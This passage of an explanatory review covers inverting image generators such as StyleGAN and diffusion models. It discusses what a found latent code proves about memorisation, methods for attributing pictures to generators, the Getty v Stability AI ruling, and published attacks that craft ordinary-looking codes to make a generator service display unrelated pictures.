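They then ran 1,000 search steps for each of 100 celebrity portraits. With an ordinary StyleGAN2 and a W+ code, the LPIPS error was 0.185. The enlarged code reduced it to 0.070, and a separate enlarged code for each layer reduced it to 0.033. But ordinary samples became somewhat less realistic (FID rose from 3.88 to 5.05), and training took about 6% longer and used about a quarter more memory.

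The enlarged code avoided most of the usual trade-off. Poirier-Ginter and colleagues blended every pair of reconstructed portraits and computed the FID of the halfway pictures. The FID was 53.0 for the ordinary W+ codes and 53.5 for the enlarged ones, so the closer matches barely worsened the blends. It rose to 57.6 when each layer had a separate enlarged code, an arrangement that was not used in the generator's training.

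Some error remained even though the code had more numbers than the picture. A larger code does not guarantee that every picture has a code, because many codes can produce the same picture. Poirier-Ginter and colleagues found that searches from different random starts led to more varied codes for the same portrait than in the ordinary generator, so some of the extra numbers were redundant. The search may also have stopped before reaching the best code.

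The training and test pictures were all faces. The experiment shows that a larger code helps a generator reproduce unfamiliar faces, but it did not test cars or cats. It also tested the effect of code size, not the number of weights. Because the larger code required training a new generator, a user of the released StyleGAN cannot get the same benefit by changing the search.

### How close the best methods come

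*MambaStyle* (Lopez, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2025) compared many of these methods on the same celebrity portraits. Its own encoder, like StyleFeatureEditor, produces both a code and a feature map.

| Method | What it sets for each picture | LPIPS error | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| e4e encoder (2021) | W+ code, kept close to W | 0.199 | 0.034 |
| pSp encoder (2020) | W+ code | 0.161 | 0.034 |
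| HyperStyle (2021) | Code and weight changes | 0.098 | 0.275 |
| Pivotal tuning (2021) | Code, then weights | 0.085 | 124 |
| MambaStyle (2025) | Code and feature map | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| StyleFeatureEditor (2024) | Code and feature map | 0.019 | 0.070 |

The scores from 2020 and 2021 are out of date. The two newest encoders reproduce images more closely than pivotal tuning did, thousands of times faster and without changing the generator's weights. They also weaken the case for an unavoidable trade-off between accurate reproduction and good editing, since both did better than e4e on the edits that Lopez and colleagues tested, although e4e was designed for editing. But the score for those edits is an FID, so e4e's worse result may partly reflect detail it lost before the edit.

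LPIPS scores from different papers are hard to compare. Roich and colleagues measured 0.40 for e4e, twice what Lopez and colleagues reported, although both used portraits from the same collection. Differences in how they resized the pictures or computed LPIPS may explain this.

Even the best of these matches are not exact at the pixel level. MambaStyle's average squared pixel error was 0.001, a typical error of about 1.5% or 3% of the brightness range, depending on how Lopez and colleagues scaled the pixel values. The 2019 noise search had a typical error of about 0.5 to 1%, though on different pictures. *High-Fidelity Image Inpainting with Multimodal Guided GAN Inversion* (2025), which fills in missing parts of photographs, adds feature maps because W+ codes alone do not reproduce the known pixels exactly.

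We can learn little from these results about out-of-domain pictures. Lopez and colleagues tested a face generator on faces and a car generator on cars, where the LPIPS error was 0.031. *Condition Matters in Full-head 3D GANs* (2026) reports realistic reconstructions of 100 photographs with several 3D head generators, but it uses pivotal tuning and attributes the realism to the changed weights. Research on inversion has increasingly turned to diffusion models, as in *Latent Bias Alignment for High-Fidelity Diffusion Inversion in Real-World Image Reconstruction* (2026). Of all these methods, the 2019 noise search still has the closest measured matches to cats, cars and paintings with an unaltered face generator. It could adjust 2.8 million noise values as well as the code.

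## Why can a network represent pictures unlike anything it was trained on?

Counting the numbers involved gives part of the answer. A colour picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels has 3,145,728 colour values, three per pixel. The table compares this with the numbers a user can choose for StyleGAN, each stored in the usual 32 bits.

| What the user sets | Numbers | Stored size | Share of the picture's 3,145,728 values |
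|---|---|---|---|
| A code in W | 512 | 2 kilobytes | 0.02% |
| A code in W+ | 9,216 | 36 kilobytes | 0.3% |
| A W+ code and the noise inputs | about 2.8 million | about 11 megabytes | 89% |

A 36-kilobyte JPEG file can hold a recognisable photograph of a car, and the program that displays it needs no information about cars. A W+ code may work much like that file, with the generator acting as the program that decodes it. The generator's weights stay fixed during the search for a code, so any difference between its reproductions of a car and a cat must come from the code. The weights supply what the reproductions share, such as ways of drawing edges, textures and shading.

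The code holds at most 36 kilobytes of information, and probably less, because changing the last digits of its numbers hardly affects the picture. When the noise inputs are included, the limit is higher than the three megabytes of the uncompressed picture, so a near-exact match found that way is even weaker evidence about the weights.

Almost no picture has a W+ code that matches it exactly. A code has 9,216 numbers, and because the picture changes gradually as the code changes, the pictures the network can produce form a set with at most 9,216 dimensions. Such a set has no volume in a space of over three million dimensions. A picture may still have a code that matches it closely, just as a line drawn on a sheet of paper has only one dimension but, if it is long and winding enough, passes within a millimetre of every point.

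But counting the numbers in a code cannot prove that a given picture has a code. For example, a network that multiplies its code by zero always outputs the same picture, however long the code is. Poirier-Ginter and colleagues built a generator whose code had more numbers than the picture had colour values, but it still reproduced the picture with some error.

### Representation error

Researchers in compressed sensing ran into this problem before StyleGAN existed. Compressed sensing reconstructs a picture from fewer measurements than it has pixels, for example to shorten an MRI scan, and this requires some assumption about the picture. *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models* (Bora, Jalal and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the picture is close to one that a trained generator can produce, and uses a gradient search to find the code whose output best fits the measurements.

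The result can be wrong because there were too few measurements, because the search ended at a poor code, or because the generator has no good code for the picture. The last of these is the representation error, the distance from the picture x to the nearest output of the generator G:

$$E(G, x) = \min_{z} \lVert G(z) - x \rVert$$

For a common type of network, Bora and colleagues prove that with enough random measurements, the code ẑ that the search finds very probably satisfies

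$$\lVert G(\hat z) - x \rVert \;\le\; 6\,E(G, x) + 3\lVert \eta \rVert + 2\epsilon$$

Here η is the noise in the measurements, and ε is how far the search ended from the best possible fit. The number of measurements needed grows with the length of the code, but only logarithmically with the size of the picture. Less noisy measurements reduce the second term and a better search reduces the third, but neither affects the first. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that no method confined to the generator's range can exactly recover a picture outside it.

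To measure the representation error, Bora and colleagues first ran the search on pictures their generators had made, which certainly have a code. The search recovered them almost perfectly. They then ran it on real test pictures with every pixel known, so any remaining error should come from the pictures lying outside the generator's range.

For pictures of the kind the generators had been trained on, the average squared error per pixel was 0.005 for handwritten digits and 0.020 for celebrity faces. These figures use different pixel scales, but both correspond to a typical error of about 7% of the brightness range. The digit generator had a code of 20 numbers for 784 pixels, and the face generator had a code of 100 numbers for 12,288 colour values.

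The same limit appeared when the number of measurements increased. The digit reconstructions stopped improving after about 100 measurements. An older method that uses no generator kept improving and overtook them after about 500.

This way of isolating representation error assumes that the search works as well on real pictures as on generated ones, which is a less safe assumption for StyleGAN. Abdal and colleagues took a reproduction found by their W+ search, used it as the next target, and repeated this seven times. Every target after the first had an exact code, because the generator had produced it from one, but the pictures still lost detail each time. So some of the error in StyleGAN reproductions comes from the search, and the generator's range is somewhat larger than the published examples suggest.

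### Generators that can output every picture

Some generators have no representation error. Asim, Daniels and colleagues (2019), in *Invertible generative models for inverse problems*, trained one called Glow on celebrity faces. Its code has as many numbers as the picture has colour values, and each of its steps can be undone. In a typical step, the network splits the numbers into two halves, leaves the first unchanged, and uses it to compute a scale and a shift that it applies to the second. To undo the step, the network computes the same scale and shift from the unchanged half, then subtracts the shift from the other half and divides by the scale.

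Every step of the network can be run backwards, so every picture has exactly one code. This follows from the architecture and is true even before training. Training on faces changes how likely each picture is to appear in ordinary sampling, but a picture of a stop sign still has a code. Finding a code for a picture is therefore no evidence about what this kind of generator was trained on.

Glow's ability to represent any picture helped it reconstruct unusual faces. The celebrity collection contains few people with beards or glasses, and when Asim and colleagues reconstructed a photograph of a man who had both, an ordinary GAN removed them but Glow kept them. The drawback is that "every undesired image is also in the range" of pictures Glow can produce, so the range alone cannot separate faces from static.

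Glow was designed to be invertible. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) asked which ordinary architectures are also surjective, meaning that every possible output has at least one input that produces it. They call an architecture "almost always" surjective if the exceptions, among both weight settings and outputs, have zero volume, so training is extremely unlikely to end at an exception.

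Their main result covers layers of the form

$$g(x) = f(\mathrm{LN}(x)) + x$$

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales its input to a standard size, and f is any continuous function. Because the input to f has a limited size, the size of its output never exceeds some bound M. To produce a target y, the input x must equal y − f(LN(x)). That expression maps every point in a ball of radius M + ‖y‖ + 1 to a point in the same ball. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point unchanged, and that point is the required input.

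Diffusion models that add no fresh noise use steps of the same form. Each step adds a correction to the current picture, computed by a network that normalises its input. Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that such models can produce any output from some starting noise, whatever they were trained on. Many diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion, generate a compressed version of the picture and then expand it. For those, the result covers every compressed version, but expanding them may not produce every picture.

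The theorem proves that the starting noise exists, but it gives no way to find it and no estimate of how likely it is to come up. The theorem does not extend to StyleGAN, because it requires a network to take in as many numbers as it puts out. Jiang and Haghtalab show that even when those numbers are equal, plain two-layer networks with the common ReLU or GeLU activation functions are not almost always surjective.

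### Fitting the weights to one picture

The best evidence that neural networks can fit anything comes from untrained networks, and it concerns the weights and not the code.

In *Deep Image Prior*, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) took a convolutional network, which computes each value from a small neighbourhood of the previous layer, and gave it random weights. They fed it a fixed grid of random numbers and adjusted its two million weights until the output matched one picture, which was the only training data. They tried this with a natural photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the same photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. The error fell quickly for the first two pictures and slowly for the other two, although the network could eventually fit almost any picture.

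Because of this difference in speed, the method can clean up a damaged photograph. With a heavily compressed JPEG, the output after 2,400 steps showed most of the picture without the compression artefacts, but by 50,000 steps the network had reproduced the artefacts too.

In *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators*, Heckel and Soltanolkotabi (2020) traced the preference for natural pictures to fixed averaging filters. They studied the deep decoder, a simpler network that repeatedly enlarges a small grid by averaging neighbouring values, and whose learned weights only mix channels at each pixel. When over-parameterised, with more weights than the picture has pixels, it can represent any picture, including noise, but it fitted natural pictures much faster than noise. When they replaced the fixed filters with learned ones, most of this difference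 disappeared.

They prove this for a two-layer version. A picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from broad, smooth ones to very fine ones. After τ steps of fitting, the remaining error in pattern i is roughly its original size multiplied by

$$(1 - \eta\sigma_i^2)^{\tau}$$

where η is the step size and σ_i depends on the averaging filter. The values of σ_i fall quickly as the patterns get finer. Suppose ησ_i² is 0.1 for a smooth pattern and 0.0001 for a fine one. After 100 steps, less than a hundredth of a percent of the smooth pattern's error is left, compared with 99% of the fine one's. Natural pictures consist mostly of smooth patterns, while noise contains all of them equally.

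In a second paper, *Compressive sensing with un-trained neural networks* (2020), Heckel and Soltanolkotabi reconstructed pictures from a quarter as many measurements as pixels. The network could have fitted those measurements with many different pictures, but it converged to one close to the original, even without early stopping. A smooth picture came out better than a photograph of grass.

In all these experiments the input stays fixed and the weights change, so each picture ends up with its own network. The search that found cats in StyleGAN kept the weights fixed and changed the input instead. A network that can fit any picture when its two million weights can change may be able to draw very little once they are fixed. Daniels, Hand and Heckel (2020), in *Reducing the Representation Error of GAN Image Priors Using the Deep Decoder*, tried both methods on one face generator. When they searched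 only for its input code, it often produced a different person's face. When they also adjusted its roughly 18 million weights, more than 360 for each colour value, it fitted the data almost perfectly.

The number of free weights also matters in the deep decoder. Daniels and colleagues report that when the network has fewer weights than the picture has values, it still represents natural pictures well but can no longer fit noise.

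### What helps a face generator draw a car

StyleGAN's versatility has several plausible explanations. The W+ code is long, the convolutional structure suits natural pictures, the filters learned from faces may be useful for other subjects, and the training photographs were unusually varied. The most informative experiment used smaller face generators.

In *Generator Surgery for Compressed Sensing*, Smedemark-Margulies, Park and colleagues (2021) removed the first few blocks of layers from trained generators and searched directly for the values that enter the remaining layers. For one generator of 128 × 128 faces, the search could adjust about 41,000 numbers, five sixths of the number of colour values in the picture. They measured, in decibels of PSNR, how closely the whole and the shortened generator could reproduce two kinds of pictures.

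| Target pictures | Whole generator | First blocks removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures made by the whole generator | 55.7 | 45.1 |
| Photographs from its training data | 20.5 | 42.3 |

The whole generator reproduced its own pictures almost exactly, so the search worked. Its poor score on the training photographs must therefore be mostly representation error. A related test also found no improvement from using six times as many restarts and four times as many steps. Removing the early blocks reduced the typical error on those photographs from about 9% of the brightness range to less than 1%.

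Removing the generator's early blocks raised the PSNR by roughly 10 decibels for each of three generators on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. The whole generator had drawn face-like shapes into pictures that contained no faces. Smedemark-Margulies and colleagues suggest that much of the bias towards the training subject may come from the early blocks.

Removing blocks both lengthens the code and discards layers specialised in faces. A control separated the effect of the code's length from that of the learned weights by giving the shortened generator random weights. The search had just as many numbers to adjust, but the reconstructions were considerably worse, both for faces and for COCO. A long code and a convolutional structure are therefore not enough to explain the results. Training on faces had given the later layers something useful for ordinary scenes. Abdal and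 colleagues' failure with a randomly weighted StyleGAN also suggests this.

Daniels and colleagues found a weaker sign of the same thing with photographs of birds. They added the output of a face generator to that of a deep decoder, and the search set how much of each to use. The face generator contributed less for birds than for faces, but the mixture was still slightly better than the deep decoder alone.

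The effect of varied training data is harder to assess. Abdal and colleagues report that with earlier GANs, even reproductions of faces did not look like the same person, and they credit the improvement to both StyleGAN's design and its more varied training photographs. Asim and colleagues found that a Progressive GAN trained on a narrower set of celebrities failed completely to reproduce darker skin tones and accessories. These comparisons do not separate the effect of variety from the effects of the generator's design or differences between subjects. That separation is easier with small GANs.

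Varied training data is not enough by itself. Smedemark-Margulies and colleagues tested BigGAN, which was trained on ImageNet, a collection of a thousand kinds of objects. When they used it to fill in missing pixels in COCO photographs, its PSNR was only 13 to 15 decibels. Removing early blocks raised this to 23 or 24. Very varied data may not be necessary either, since the shortened face generators worked on everyday scenes after training only on celebrities.

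Flexible inputs and generic later layers together best explain these results. W+ leaves StyleGAN's early layers in place, but the search can use the later layers' separate codes to override much of what the early ones produce. This agrees with the conjecture that StyleGAN paints cars over a hidden face. The convolutional structure probably helps too, because StyleGAN also enlarges its feature maps with fixed smoothing filters. However, the proofs about such filters cover fitting weights, not searching for codes.

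### How arbitrary the pictures can be

Abdal and colleagues conclude that "any type of image can be embedded" in W+, but they reproduced some of their 25 test pictures better than others. The average final loss was more than twice as high for cats as for faces, four times as high for cars and eleven times as high for paintings. The search converged after about 1,000 steps for a face, 3,000 for a cat, dog or car, and 5,000 for a painting. *RefineStyle* (2024) changes the generator's filters to suit each picture, on the grounds that W+ codes miss details, particularly in out-of-domain pictures.

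W+ cannot reproduce some pictures, such as television static, even roughly. A W+ code holds at most 294,912 bits, or 0.094 bits for each colour value. Rate-distortion theory, which deals with lossy compression, gives the smallest average error that any method can achieve with a given number of bits. For random static with bell-curve brightness values, 0.094 bits per value can reduce the typical error by only about 6% compared with a plain grey picture. This limit holds for any generator and any search method. Nearly all patterns of static therefore have no good code, though a few may.

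Photographs avoid this limit because they are predictable. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a photograph can be compressed to 36 kilobytes, whereas static cannot. Fine, irregular textures such as gravel or dense print fall in between. The 25 pictures are too few to show where W+ starts to fail.

The bit limit no longer matters once the noise inputs are included, because their 2.8 million 32-bit numbers hold more information than the picture does. But there are still only about 2.7 noise values for every three colour values, so exact matches remain impossible for almost all pictures. How close a match can get depends on what the layers do with the noise. The 39 to 45 decibels reported for the noise search were measured on photographs and paintings, so they are little evidence of how closely it could match static.

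Smaller generators with short codes can represent a far narrower range of pictures. An unaltered generator of handwritten digits cannot produce the cartoon devil that Rawat and colleagues planted in an altered one. The evidence suggests that StyleGAN can produce recognisable likenesses of many photographs and paintings using W+ alone, and close copies of at least some of them when the noise inputs are used as well.

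## Does finding a code prove that the model learned the picture?

Suppose that someone finds a W+ code from which a face generator reproduces a photograph of a car, and concludes that the generator's weights store the photograph. This conclusion requires four things to be true:

- The released generator, with its weights unchanged, outputs something close to the photograph.
- The details specific to this photograph come from the weights and not from the code.
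- The weights acquired those details in training.
- They acquired them from this photograph and not from similar ones.

Finding a code shows only that the generator can produce the picture. A W+ code is long enough to hold a compressed version of the photograph, so the search may have put the details into the code without the model having learned them. Invertible generators such as Glow can reproduce any picture even before training.

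A network can also learn from other pictures how to reproduce one it wasn't trained on. Albright and McCloskey (2019), in *Source Generator Attribution via Inversion*, trained one small network only on even handwritten digits and another only on odd ones. The even-digit network produced a good approximation of a 9 from a code of only 32 numbers.

Failing to find a code doesn't prove that the picture was absent from training either. When Karras and colleagues searched W for codes that would reproduce photographs from StyleGAN2's own training data, the results differed clearly from the originals. The same search recovered the generator's own pictures almost perfectly, so a poor search is an unlikely explanation. A face generator can therefore lack a close W code for a face it was trained on, even if it has a W+ code for a cat that wasn't in its training data.

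How much a match tells us depends on how likely it was anyway. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds that the generator learned the picture by

$$\frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{learned})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{not learned})}$$

If a search can match nearly any photograph, a match is almost certain whether or not the model learned the picture, so finding one barely changes the odds that it did. A more informative test makes matches rare for pictures the model has not learned, or at least measures how often they happen, for example by running the search on a model that has learned nothing.

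### Inverting an untrained diffusion model

Inverting a diffusion model usually means running its generation process backwards. In the version without fresh noise, each generation step turns a noisy picture z_t into a slightly cleaner one, z_{t−1}. Rearranging the formula for that step gives

$$z_t = C_1 z_{t-1} + C_2\,\epsilon(z_t, t)$$

where ε is the noise that the network predicts, and C₁ and C₂ are known constants for each step. The difficulty is that z_t, the unknown, is also on the right-hand side. Standard inversion replaces the prediction for z_t with the one for z_{t−1}, which is nearly the same if the steps are small. It starts from the target picture (in Stable Diffusion, a compressed version of it) and repeats the step until it reaches what should be pure noise. Generating from this noise should then bring the picture back.

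Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (*TINA+*, 2026) tried this with a diffusion network that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Their targets were 50 pictures in the style of Van Gogh and 50 of the singer Taylor Swift. They regenerated the pictures without a text prompt and used classifiers to check whether the results still showed the style or the singer.

| Inversion method, with random weights | Van Gogh style recognised | Taylor Swift recognised |
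|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48% | 86% |
| With each step refined | 60% | 88% |
| Refined, and started from a partly noised target | 28% | 60% |
| The same, with a penalty for low energy | 0% | 0% |

Refining a step means adjusting z_t so that the two sides of the formula agree more closely. Refinement made false matches more common, so a more accurate inversion is not necessarily better evidence that the model learned the picture.

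The false matches probably occur because inversion and generation largely undo each other, whatever the network predicts. For example, if a random network always predicted zero noise, inversion would just multiply the picture by C₁ at every step, shrinking its values towards zero, so the supposed noise would be a faint copy of the picture. Generation would then divide by the same constants and restore the picture.

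The penalty in the table is meant to prevent this kind of shrinkage. Xiang and colleagues define the energy of an intermediate picture as the sum of its squared values. If noise is added to a picture z₀ in the normal way, the expected energy at step t is

$$m_t = \bar\alpha_t \lVert z_0 \rVert^2 + (1 - \bar\alpha_t) D$$

where D is the number of values in the picture, and ᾱ_t falls from 1 to nearly 0 as noise replaces the picture. The energy should therefore move from that of the original picture towards D, which is normally higher. In the trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 it roughly did so, but in the random network it fell. The penalty applies only when the energy is more than ten standard deviations below the expected value.

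The penalty eliminated the false matches, but a path with normal energy is still weak evidence that a model has learned a picture. Energy is a single number, and many unnatural paths could have a normal value. The experiment also did not include a more relevant control, a network trained on other pictures. StyleGAN reproduced cats badly with random weights but well after training on faces. A diffusion model trained only on faces might likewise reproduce a cat along a path with normal energy.

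### Comparing training pictures with unseen ones

A better control is to keep the model the same and change the picture. In *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019) kept some photographs out of training, then searched for codes for both these and the training photographs. The length of the code, the quality of the search and the generator's general knowledge of faces affect both groups equally. If the generator still reproduces the training photographs more accurately, it has probably retained something specific to them.

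They summarised the difference as

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{median error on unseen pictures} - \text{median error on training pictures}}{\text{median error on unseen pictures}}$$

and used a statistical test to check whether the two sets of errors could plausibly come from the same distribution.

Three standard GANs showed no sign of memorisation, but generators that learn to reproduce particular pictures did. One of these, GLO, has no discriminator. It assigns each training picture a fixed random code and trains the weights to turn that code into the picture. Another, AEGAN, combines a discriminator with an encoder and a penalty for reconstructing the training pictures badly. The table shows results for celebrity faces.

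| Generator | Training pictures | Median error, training | Median error, unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | 26,000 | 0.0331 | 0.0339 | 2% |
| GLO | 128 | 0.0010 | 0.0330 | 97% |
| GLO | 1,024 | 0.0020 | 0.0081 | 76% |
| GLO | 8,192 | 0.0030 | 0.0036 | 18% |
| GLO | 26,000 | 0.0043 | 0.0044 | 4% |
| AEGAN | 8,192 | 0.0742 | 0.0884 | 16% |
| AEGAN | 26,000 | 0.0996 | 0.1010 | 2% |

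The test detected memorisation in GLO and AEGAN with up to 8,192 training pictures but not with 26,000. It also detected memorisation in CycleGAN, which translates between two kinds of pictures, with 256 and 4,096 training pictures. FID did not reveal the memorisation in GLO.

Webster and colleagues could not train good GANs on the small sets, so they tested GANs only at sizes where GLO and AEGAN also showed no memorisation. Their results therefore don't show that GANs are less prone to memorising. The number of training pictures may matter more than the type of generator.

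The test can also miss memorisation of a few pictures. If a generator stored ten of its 26,000 training photographs, the median would hardly change. Webster and colleagues noticed that a GAN trained on photographs of towers produced recognisable pictures of the Eiffel Tower. To look for partial copying of faces, they repeated the test on eyes and mouths alone and found no significant difference.

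This test requires the training pictures and comparable unseen ones, which someone who has only downloaded a generator may not have. StyleGAN's training photographs are public, but NVIDIA trained the model on all 70,000, so the unseen faces would have to come from another collection. Any gap in the results might then reflect differences between the collections.

### Pictures that appear in ordinary sampling

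A code drawn at random, unlike one chosen to reproduce a photograph, carries no information about any particular picture. If it produces a detailed match to a training photograph, the detail must come from the weights. With enough samples, some will resemble training photographs by chance, but chance will not reproduce details such as the dent and the sticker on a particular stop sign.

Even if a generator produces no exact copies, one can check whether its pictures are suspiciously close to the training data. In *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection*, Bai, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) did this for BigGAN trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of objects. They used the features of an image-recognition network to measure the distance from each of about 2,000 generated pictures to the nearest training picture, then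 did the same for real photographs that were not in the training data.

A generator that had learned only the general distribution should produce pictures about as far from the training data as new photographs are. Bai and colleagues found that BigGAN's pictures were closer, which suggests some memorisation, though not that any of them was a copy. Webster and colleagues had found no memorisation in an older GAN trained on the same collection. Both results can be right, because the two groups studied different generators and asked different questions. Webster and colleagues tested whether training pictures are easier to reproduce than others, while Bai and colleagues tested whether ordinary outputs cluster around the training pictures.

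Suppliers can reduce this clustering. Each time they updated the generator, Bai and colleagues discarded generated pictures that were too close to a training picture. Memorisation fell, often without a loss of quality, but training took about twice as long.

The user of a text-to-image diffusion model chooses the prompt, but a short caption cannot specify the details of a photograph. One can therefore enter the caption of a training photograph, generate pictures from many random starting noises, and check whether the same picture keeps appearing. Researchers have recovered near-copies of training photographs from Stable Diffusion this way, mostly of photographs that appeared many times in the training data. Such a result is much stronger evidence of memorisation than a code found by inversion. Finding no copies is less conclusive, because researchers can try only a small share of the possible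 prompts and noises.

### Identifying the generator that made a picture

Inversion is more useful for attribution, or working out which generator made a given picture. Albright and McCloskey search for a code in each candidate generator and choose the generator with the lowest error. The other candidates act as controls. In a test with 500 pictures from each of three face GANs, this method correctly attributed 95% of the pictures from one GAN and all of those from the other two.

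The method can distinguish very similar networks. In another test, two digit generators had the same design and were trained on the same pictures in the same order. They differed only in their initial random weights, yet the method still attributed more than 70% of the digits with very high confidence.

Karras and colleagues tested whether a picture came from StyleGAN2 by searching W for the closest match and measuring its LPIPS error. The errors for generated pictures and real photographs barely overlapped, so a low error was good evidence that StyleGAN2 had made the picture. The two groups were harder to separate with the original StyleGAN. Searching W+ instead would ruin the test, because it would make matches more likely for pictures that the generator did not make.

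In *On Attribution of Deepfakes* (2020), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tried to identify whether Progressive GAN, StyleGAN or StyleGAN2 had made each of 6,000 faces. They searched for the 512 sampled numbers behind each face, with three random starts for each generator, and identified the right generator 97.62% of the time. Of the 143 errors, 120 were on StyleGAN pictures. Accuracy was 90.9% when the candidates were twelve closely related models, the three originals and nine slightly retrained copies. Changing a picture can also make attribution less accurate, and mirroring raised the error rate to about 25%.

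The main weakness is that the method always chooses one of the candidates, even if the picture came from somewhere else. Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing the correct model from the twelve. The method then chose another model of the same design 98% of the time. Such a result could help an investigator, but accusing the developer of the chosen model would be wrong.

A matching code also doesn't reveal which code originally produced the picture. None of the 18,000 searches by Zhang and colleagues ended closer to the original code than it started, though many of the resulting pictures matched well. Many different codes evidently lead to nearly the same picture.

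### Proving that a generator did not make a picture

Because inversion can match pictures that a generator never made, someone could use it to frame a developer. They could take an offensive picture, search for StyleGAN inputs that reproduce it, and present those inputs as proof that the generator made it.

Zhang and colleagues argue that anyone who controls the inputs to StyleGAN's last layer can make it output any picture. Part of this argument is wrong, because they propose setting the number that the code adds to each feature map to the target picture, and a single number per map cannot represent a picture. However, the noise inputs have a value for every pixel, and Abdal and colleagues found very close matches by searching over them. The risk of framing is therefore real, even if StyleGAN cannot output every picture exactly.

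One defence is to reject evidence that depends on unusual inputs, such as a W+ code with eighteen unrelated vectors or noise that contains an outline of the picture. Zhang and colleagues propose a stronger one, a public log of everything a generator produces. For each picture, the developer records the code, a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the model, and a hash of the picture. The developer signs the entry, and other computers run the model again to check it before adding it to a shared blockchain. If a picture has no entry, the developer can cite that as evidence that they did not make it.

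The log only helps if the developer records every picture. A dishonest developer could generate a picture and not log it, and the checks would miss this because they cover only submitted entries. Changing a single pixel also changes the hash, so an edited copy of a logged picture would appear to be missing from the log. Once the weights are public, the developer's log does not cover what other people generate with them, so a log is better suited to a company that keeps its model on its own servers. Even then, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that rerunning a large generator may be impractical on existing blockchains.

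### What courts have decided

Whether weights contain a copy can also decide a copyright case. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in the English High Court. During the trial, Getty dropped a key part of its case because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). But it still argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy". If the court agreed, importing and distributing the model in the UK would be restricted.

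The judge rejected this argument in November 2025. According to Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025), she accepted that an intangible model could count as an "article" under the law, and that infringing copies had influenced this model's weights. But she found that the model had learned patterns and features without its weights ever storing the visual information in the photographs. The judgment, quoted by Sookman (2025), held that an article stops being an infringing copy when it no longer contains the copy. A model that never contained one is therefore not an infringing copy, even if its training used infringing copies.

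The Munich ruling on song lyrics, in the case that the German music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, came in the same month. The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the courts made different findings about what two different models stored. The English finding also doesn't rule out that Stable Diffusion memorised some photographs, and the near-copies recovered by prompting show that it did.

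Tobitt reported that the English judge allowed Getty to appeal because the meaning of "infringing copy" has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Getty argues that a model can be an infringing copy without containing an actual copy. If the Court of Appeal agrees, evidence about what the weights store would matter much less in such cases. The hearing was due in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

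A ruling for Getty would matter most for models that people download. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that downloading Stable Diffusion brings its weights into the UK, while the weights behind the web version stay on servers abroad. Presumably, the web version would not infringe even if the downloadable weights did.

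## Can a user who chooses the input make a service output any picture?

Someone who finds a code for an offensive picture could use it to attack a website. *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models* (Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi, 2019) describes a hypothetical site that runs a generator, lets visitors supply the code, and stores the resulting pictures for others to see. An attacker could search for a code that reproduces a pornographic picture and submit it, and the site would display the picture under its owner's name. The paper compares this to cross-site scripting, in which a website passes one visitor's malicious input on to others.

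The attacker needs the weights to run the search. The weights are often easy to get because many sites use public generators, and some run the generator in the visitor's browser to save server time.

*Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) had already described an attack on autoencoders, which use one network to compress a picture into a code and another to rebuild the picture from it. In their scenario, the victim sends a friend what looks like a picture of a kitten, but the friend's computer rebuilds it as a request for money. The attacker changes the picture before it is compressed, and can only make the model output a kind of picture it can already produce. Pasquini and colleagues instead choose the code directly and aim for pictures unlike anything in the training data.

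### Searching for an ordinary-looking code

Pasquini and colleagues assume that the site runs a statistical test on each code before using it, and rejects the code if its numbers probably did not come from the sampling distribution. Such a test would catch a code with many extreme values, so the attacker needs a code that reproduces the picture and also looks like an ordinary sample.

The search minimises the distance between the output and the target picture x, plus a penalty for unusual codes:

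$$L(z) = d(x, G(z)) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \omega_i \left(\mu_i - \tilde\mu_i(z)\right)^2$$

Here μ̃ᵢ(z) is the i-th moment of the code, the average of its numbers, each raised to the i-th power. μᵢ is the value expected under the sampling distribution, and ωᵢ weights each difference. For a standard normal, the first four moments are 0, 1, 0 and 3. Creswell and Bharath had used a similar penalty for the mean and standard deviation only. Pasquini and colleagues used four moments for normal codes and six for codes drawn uniformly between −1 and 1.

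### What the small generators could draw

They trained DCGAN generators, an early convolutional design, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers (SVHN), and handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds. The codes had 100, 256 or 512 numbers. The 128 target pictures, each 32 × 32 pixels, were faces, shoes, handwritten characters and everyday objects, 32 of each.

The table shows the average squared error per colour value for generators with normal codes, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

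| Training pictures | 100 numbers | 256 numbers | 512 numbers | 512 numbers, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0106 | 0.0051 | 0.0037 | 0.0027 |
| House numbers | 0.0186 | 0.0114 | 0.0095 | 0.0053 |
| Coloured digits | 0.0631 | 0.0529 | 0.0437 | 0.0259 |

With CIFAR-10, the longer code reduced the typical error from about 10% of the brightness range to 6%, and the targets were easy to recognise. Making the codes look ordinary reduced accuracy somewhat, but the attack still worked.

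The small size of the pictures helped. A code of 512 numbers has one number for every six colour values in a 32 × 32 picture, whereas a W+ code has one for every 341 in a full-size StyleGAN picture. Pasquini and colleagues also reproduced unrelated pictures with a Progressive GAN trained on 128 × 128 faces, but they give only examples and no error figures.

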